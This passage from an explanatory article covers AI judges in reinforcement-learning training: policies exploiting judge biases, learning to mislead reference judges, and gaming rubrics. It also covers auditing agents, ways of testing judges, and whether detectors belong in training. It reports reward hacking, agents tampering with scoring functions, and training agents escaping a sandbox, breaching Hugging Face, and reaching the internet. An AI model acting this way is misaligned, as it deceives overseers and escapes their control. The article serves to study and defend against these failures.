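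The starting steps for some biases are also uncertain. Exploitation of the layout bias began between steps 301 and 443, depending on the thresholds. Use of the layout spread slowly, perhaps because it was hard for a small model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the layout directly, it succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other habits.

The last column shows scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others. Training without a planted bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every exploited bias therefore reduced the model's ability. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, yet self-praise did the most damage in both datasets, so an exploit that appears late in training isn't necessarily mild.

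### Finding the start of exploitation in the logs

Outside an experiment, developers don't have a separate score without the bias, so Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that is given only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each training step. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the change is, and searches for the step where it began.

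With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs with exploitation. Four fell within the plausible range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps too early. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which read three examples at each of 16 fixed steps without comparing them, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

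The audits cost about five cents each, so developers could run them routinely. All six runs in this comparison contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also sometimes estimated well when a change happened but described the change wrongly. It looks for one conspicuous habit, so it may work less well when a policy exploits several milder biases together.

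### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score a large collection of answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some of the small judges reasoned first and others gave a score directly. Each then supplied the reward for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

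All the policies trained with judges that did not reason got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Penalising a policy for drifting too far from the original model did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric for each prompt.

The experiment measured success by the reference judge's scores. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, these scores kept rising and increased sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of the Llama policies, they found that it had learned to mislead the reference judge instead of doing what users asked. The reference judge still gave the answers high scores after they revised its instructions several times to target this behaviour.

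The answers also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. This small Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3 and above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. On harder prompts, it scored only 39.1%, against o3's 86.8%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that chose the better of two answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Policies based on Qwen models did not score this well, so the effect depends on the starting model.

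Testing the small judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted these outcomes. The next table shows their agreement with the reference judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | How the reference judge scored the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores fell as training went on |
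| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Scores fell as training went on |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the reference scores | 86.0 | No lasting high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores, from misleading answers |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores, from misleading answers |

Two of these judges had almost identical agreement (86.0 and 85.9) but led to opposite results. A small judge that learns to imitate the reference judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses. A policy that fools the small judge could then fool the reference judge too. GPT-4.1's scores suggest that different models share some of these weaknesses. Anyone who saw the reference judge's scores rise but did not read the answers would have taken the scores as proof of success.

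### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric error in their medical run with the strong judge. The panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubrics and once without. On 432 questions, the panel's majority had a clear preference both times. It chose the trained model's answer on 373 of these with the rubrics, but the untrained model's answer on 355 without them. Adding the rubric switched its choice from the untrained model to the trained one on 304 questions.

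The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubrics reward, and the rubrics rarely penalised padding or mistakes.

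Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, since they did not retrain the model with different rubrics. They found that, among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, which is still a problem for a patient who relies on the answer.

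The judges without rubrics also had instructions, which listed the five qualities in the table, linked the correctness rating to the number of false claims, and favored a short accurate answer over a long one with several mistakes. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they put long answers at a disadvantage, and a different prompt could have produced a smaller gap. No people compared the two models' answers, so the estimate of how much quality fell depends entirely on AI judges.

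### Which fault a stronger judge repairs

Weak judges caused much of the trouble in these experiments, and the evidence suggests that better judges can reduce the part that comes from judge error. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge greatly reduced the number of wrongly awarded credits and stopped the exploitation rate from rising. Overall quality, as rated without rubrics, still fell, but by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science.

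But GPT-OSS-120B is also the reference judge that the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to mislead. Those policies' scores jumped only after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas the medical runs lasted about 475. The two studies used different training setups, so their step counts are not directly comparable, and it is unclear whether a longer medical run would have exposed the same weakness. Even if a judge is not misled in one training run, it could still be misled in a longer run or by a different policy.

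A stronger judge does not fix a flawed rubric, because applying the criteria more accurately does not supply the ones that are missing. The panel's models were at least as capable as the training judge, and they still preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubrics.

The rubric itself has to change, for instance by giving more weight to penalties for false or irrelevant content, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not test. Such criteria are harder to apply. A judge can check that an answer includes a particular fact just by finding it, but has to know which statements are false to check that the answer contains no medical errors. A more complete rubric may therefore need a better judge. Dropping the rubric and rewarding an overall impression is not safe either, because most of the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments scored answers in roughly that way.

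A rubric for an agent's work could easily have the same imbalance. Developers can list the results they want, but they can't list every form of scope violation or false report that should be absent. Coded checks used as a gate can cover some of these. None of these three studies tested this on an agent that uses tools.

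## How a judge is tested and protected

Mahmoud and colleagues needed a panel of other models to regrade the same answers before they could tell that GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge. Anyone who relies on a judge needs a similar comparison, which four tests provide: labelling a sample by hand, planting known failures, changing details that should not affect the verdict, and repeating the measurement when the agent changes.

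### Labelling a sample by hand

People read a random sample of runs and mark each one good or bad without seeing the judge's verdict. Suppose they label 200 runs, and the judge passed 8 of the 40 they marked bad and failed 16 of the 160 they marked good. Its false-pass rate is then 20% and its false-fail rate 10%. The false-pass rate is based on only 40 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10% to 35%. The interval for the false-fail rate is about 6% to 16%. If the agent failed in only 5% of its runs, the same 200 labels would cover about ten bad runs, too few for a useful estimate of the false-pass rate.

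The sample of runs used to test a judge has to include some that the judge accepted. Evaluators often review only the runs a judge flags, so they can find its false fails but none of its false passes.

Labellers also need a question they can answer from the transcript. *Misalignment classifiers*, a LessWrong post, points out that intentional misalignment depends on the agent as well as on the run. A wrong answer could be an attempt to deceive or an honest mistake, and the transcript may look the same either way. Some cases are clear, such as agents that tampered with a scoring function and could later report that this broke the specification. For the rest, it seems safer to label what happened, such as whether the agent claimed to have run a test that it never ran.

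If the judge applies a rubric, some labellers should work without it, so that their labels can also reveal rubric errors.

### Planting known failures

When real failures are rare, an evaluator can create some by damaging good runs in known ways, then count how many the judge accepts. If it accepts none of 100, its false-pass rate could still be about 3%, because a judge with that rate would accept none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). If the judge rejects all *n* planted failures, the 95% upper bound on this rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so it takes about 300 to bring the bound down to 1%.

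The bound applies only to failures like the planted ones, so it matters which failures are planted. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used 2,400 damaged answers in 22 categories to test five models then commonly used as judges. On average, they missed the damage more than half the time, though they did better with a reference answer. Those models are now several generations old.

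*RubricRobustness* takes answers that a judge has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts, or adding off-topic text. Adding text is a useful test for rubrics like the medical ones in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which rarely penalised padding. If a padded answer keeps its score, the rubric may be at fault.

Agent transcripts are harder to damage convincingly, because a change to one step affects the later ones. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this. One model plans edits that would make the run violate the rubric, another makes them message by message, and a third tracks the altered conversation so that the edits stay consistent. The tool can also edit a transcript so that it satisfies the rubric. Dev and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful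 requests to agents.

| Judge | Planted violations accepted | Compliant runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Only three transcripts separate Claude Opus 4.5 from the others in the first column, so the gap could be chance. The experiment provides better evidence of how much work it takes to prepare such a test. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety guardrails interfered with its editing. Without that review, an evaluator could blame a judge for accepting a run that contained no real violation.

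A recording of a real failure can also be used to test a judge, as a planted failure can. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But this is a single incident, and OpenAI already knew about it when it expanded the monitoring. A September incident was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

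### Changing what should not matter

A judge should change its verdict when the content changes and keep it when only the presentation does. Dev and colleagues tested both requirements with ten outputs from each of three benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench concern harmful content and mostly call for a yes-or-no verdict, while PERSUADE consists of student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often, on average, four earlier-generation judges gave the expected verdict.

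| Change to the output | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Blank lines, spacing or indentation | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version with the same content | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Rewritten so that the correct verdict flips | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do, but the first row gives reason to doubt this. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of identical copies, so layout can hardly explain the low figures in the second row.

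The layout changes seem to lower accuracy on HarmBench, but with ten outputs per test, a few verdicts could account for the drop. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than layout changes did.

Exact agreement is also a harsh measure on a six-point scale. The judges were off by an average of only 0.23 to 0.48 points on essays generated to match each score.

The last row matters most for a stack. On FORTRESS, when the correct verdict had flipped, the judges did no better than guessing, which would give the right yes-or-no verdict half the time. Stability under changes of layout means little unless the judge also reacts to changes of substance, because a judge that approved everything would be perfectly stable.

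These tests are cheap to run. Eight tests on ten outputs take 80 calls, and the published cost figures imply that no judge cost much more than $2 on any of the benchmarks. Paying people to review the altered outputs probably costs far more.

Even when a judge reads the output correctly, the recorded score can be wrong. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 on the agent transcripts because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats such faults as part of reliability. Besides accuracy, bias and correlation with other judges' errors, it records whether software could read each verdict and what the system did with unreadable ones. A system that counts unreadable verdicts as passes creates false passes, however good the judge is. The same study compares successive versions of one judge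 model, since upgrading the judge can change the measurement even if the agent stays the same.

During training, a developer could use the same idea to detect a policy that earns its reward through features that shouldn't matter. Evaluator Stress Tests, a method published in the Findings of ACL 2026, works this way. Its reported precision in reinforcement learning environments is 78.4% and its recall is 81.7%, so about one flag in five is wrong and the method misses about 18% of hacked episodes.

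However, an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures for a different method. That method used six anomaly detectors, which look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. Two of the detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which developers rarely have outside an experiment. Experts labelled the 2,156 episodes used in the evaluation, mostly consistently, but the episodes came from games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. It is unclear why two different methods have the same figures, so the figures are weak evidence that stress tests work, especially for language agents.

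### Correcting an observed pass rate

Once an evaluator knows both error rates, they can estimate how many runs are really good. The judge passes good runs at a rate of 1 minus the false-fail rate and bad runs at the false-pass rate. Adding the two groups together and solving for the share of good runs gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

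Suppose a judge passes 70% of runs, but it wrongly passes 20% of bad runs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. The true pass rate is then (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or about 71%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. This estimate is uncertain because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the 20% came from 100 bad runs, its confidence interval would be about 13% to 29%, and the true pass rate could be from about 67% to 74%.

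Now suppose that the agent changes and the judge's false-pass rate rises to 50%.

| | At calibration | After the agent changed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-fail rate | 10% | 10% |
| True rate of good runs | 71% | 50% |
| Share of accepted runs that are bad | 8% | 36% |

A developer who still used the old error rates would calculate 71% again and not notice the problem. Correcting with outdated error rates can even give a less accurate estimate than not correcting at all. If the false-pass rate had risen to 80%, the judge would pass 85% of the runs. Correcting that figure with the old rates would give 93%, although only half of the runs are good.

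With the old rates, any observed pass rate above 90% gives an estimated true rate above 100%. That is impossible, so it means that the rates no longer fit the outputs or that the sample was too small. But most stale estimates, including the two above, look plausible.

A judge's measured error rates can become outdated even when nobody trains against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it passed rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. An evaluator should therefore label a new sample whenever the agent's model or the mix of tasks changes, and at intervals during training.

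A judge becomes useless for this purpose when the denominator in the formula is too small, because a small error in the observed pass rate then causes a large error in the estimate. In the first example the denominator is 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate shifts the estimate by 1.4 points. If the false-pass rate is 80%, the denominator is 0.1 and the same error shifts the estimate by ten points.

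Gupta and Joshi also describe methods that apply similar corrections to the training signal. In one experiment where false fails depended on an answer's format, a correction raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points. These methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Nobody in the survey had tested them against false passes that a policy can learn to trigger.

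### Limiting what the judge decides

Measuring a judge's errors doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting them. Several protections can help, but the evidence for them is thin. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models.

| Protection | Error it addresses | Main cost | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
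| Moving criteria into code | The judge's errors on those criteria | Writing the checks; some new false fails | Good, in narrow tasks |
| No power to override | False passes on runs that code rejected | The code's false fails remain | Mostly indirect |
| Retraining the judge on known exploits | False passes of a known kind | Finding the exploits | One policy and judge |
| A judge kept out of training | Exploits that work only on the training judge | More computation; an unused reward signal | Mixed |
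| Hiding reasoning from graders | Reasoning written to please the grader | Graders have less evidence | One accidental exposure |
| Human review of a sample | Errors that judges share; rubric errors | Labour | Useful for detection |

Moving a criterion into code works only if the code tests the right property. In Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, one deterministic checker encouraged shortcuts during training, while another almost eliminated them. Repairs can be cheap when someone can run the code. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated loop from Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60.

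If the judge had been barred from overriding the coded rules, no exploit in the training runs from *From Accuracy to Robustness* would have earned a reward, but correct answers that the rules wrongly failed would have gone unrewarded too. A compromise is to use the judge only where the coded check provides nothing to learn from. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that consults a model that scores individual steps only when every attempt at a problem has failed. This avoided the hacking that occurred when that model supplied the whole reward. In one case, that hacking cut accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

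A developer can also retrain the judge to reject known exploits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining deals with exploits that someone has already found, as do the rules that Lyu and colleagues added to block single patterns.

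### Keeping a judge out of training

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives a simple argument for holding a test back from training. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to a misaligned AI is enough to make it pass.

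If the developer penalises failure on the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance of an aligned AI to stay at about 10%, because an AI that would have been detectably misaligned becomes undetectably misaligned instead. MacDermott acknowledges that this is a guess about how training behaves.

Alternatively, the developer can train without the test, apply it at the end and discard any AI that fails. Under the assumed rates, 9 of the 10 aligned AIs in every 100 pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concludes that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, but that using one for validation is a good idea.

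The benefit depends on how common aligned AIs are and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones. If only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott also concedes that real developers use validation results to choose what to try next, so they can still overfit to the test, though usually much less than by training on it directly.

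One commenter objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until an AI passes will eventually get a pass even if no idea works. The chance that the passing AI is aligned is then about 35%, the average of 69% if some ideas work and zero if none do.

A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the claim that holding a test back is always better. It uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

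odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned AIs ÷ pass rate of misaligned AIs) × odds of alignment before the test

Training on a test usually makes passing it weaker evidence that an AI is aligned, but may make the AI more likely to be aligned. In MacDermott's example, the odds that an AI is aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the held-back test multiplies them by 9, to even odds. Training on the test would be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned AIs above 50%, even if it made the test useless. The reply suggests this could happen if early training instils good values that persist. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly argues that training on an imperfect measure of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour.

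Repeated training can also be expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of AIs pass, so the developer needs 5 or 6 full training runs on average to get one that passes. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion. The reply recommends using failed runs to learn which ideas are bad instead of trying again at random.

The experiments with judges suggest that training against a judge is not always "doomed". Some policies improved without any sign of exploitation, at least for as long as the runs lasted. But the experiments also reveal a weakness in the case for keeping a judge out of training. MacDermott's calculation assumes that a test keeps its error rates if nobody trains on it, but policies in Zhou's and Liu and colleagues' experiments also learned to fool judges that did not supply their rewards.

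A held-back judge should therefore differ from the training judge as much as possible. Using a different model may not be enough, because judges' errors correlate strongly across models. Giving the held-back judge different evidence would probably help more. For example, if the training judge sees only the agent's report, the held-back judge could see the outcome of the run.

Running extra monitors throughout training is practical for a large developer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert about a critical security boundary if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

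### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

Developers can keep some evidence out of the rewards used in training, just as they can keep some judges out. Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they act, and monitors that read it can sometimes catch an agent planning to cheat. OpenAI tries to keep this text from the automated graders that supply rewards. If rewards depended on the reasoning, a model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave, and monitors would lose their best evidence.

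OpenAI found that it had accidentally broken this rule by letting graders see the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did not damage *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also finds that reinforcement learning at current scale does not appear to reduce monitorability much. The rule therefore guards mainly against a future risk, and a single accidental exposure can't show how a model would respond to strong or prolonged pressure on its reasoning.

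Hiding the reasoning also makes a grader harder to mislead, though it may then recognise fewer real successes, as in *Gaming the Judge*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The company does not rely on monitors alone, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

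### Human review during training

People can catch errors that every judge makes, as Liu and colleagues did when they read a policy's answers. If 5% of accepted runs contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If 0.5% do, the chance falls to 39%. The reviewer still has to recognise the exploit when it appears in the sample. An auditing agent like the one Wang and colleagues built could point reviewers to the training steps worth reading.

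Human review is unlikely to work as a large part of the reward. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar idea by replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the perfect checker every ten steps turned permanent plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the exploited pattern. A perfect checker for arithmetic takes little effort to run, but people could not grade half of a large training run. Their time is probably better used to decide when to stop a run or whether to discard it.

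### What to report

Readers can assess these tests and protections only if a study describes its checker in enough detail. Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting protocol for training with automated rewards also works well as a checklist for evaluators.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| The checker | Its identity, version and settings, including how it extracts answers; how finely it judges; any limit on output length; the separate grader used for the final evaluation |
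| Its errors | False-pass and false-fail rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks; the share of invalid verdicts |
| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; the best and final checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random or format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
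| Rewards without labels | How often the reward agrees with the correct answer |
| Data | Checked reference answers; training examples filtered by true quality; published verdicts and code |

The protocol also warns against treating *entropy*, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

Well-known studies don't do everything on this list. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's own false-pass rate, the number a reader most needs when a judge can override the rules. Mahmoud and colleagues measured their judges much more thoroughly but ran each configuration only once.

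The protocol mainly reflects research on mathematics and code, so an evaluator of agents should add a few items to it. These include the rule for combining verdicts, the evidence the judge sees, whether the agent can alter any of the checks and, if the coded checks act as a gate, the judge's false-pass rate on bad runs that passed them.
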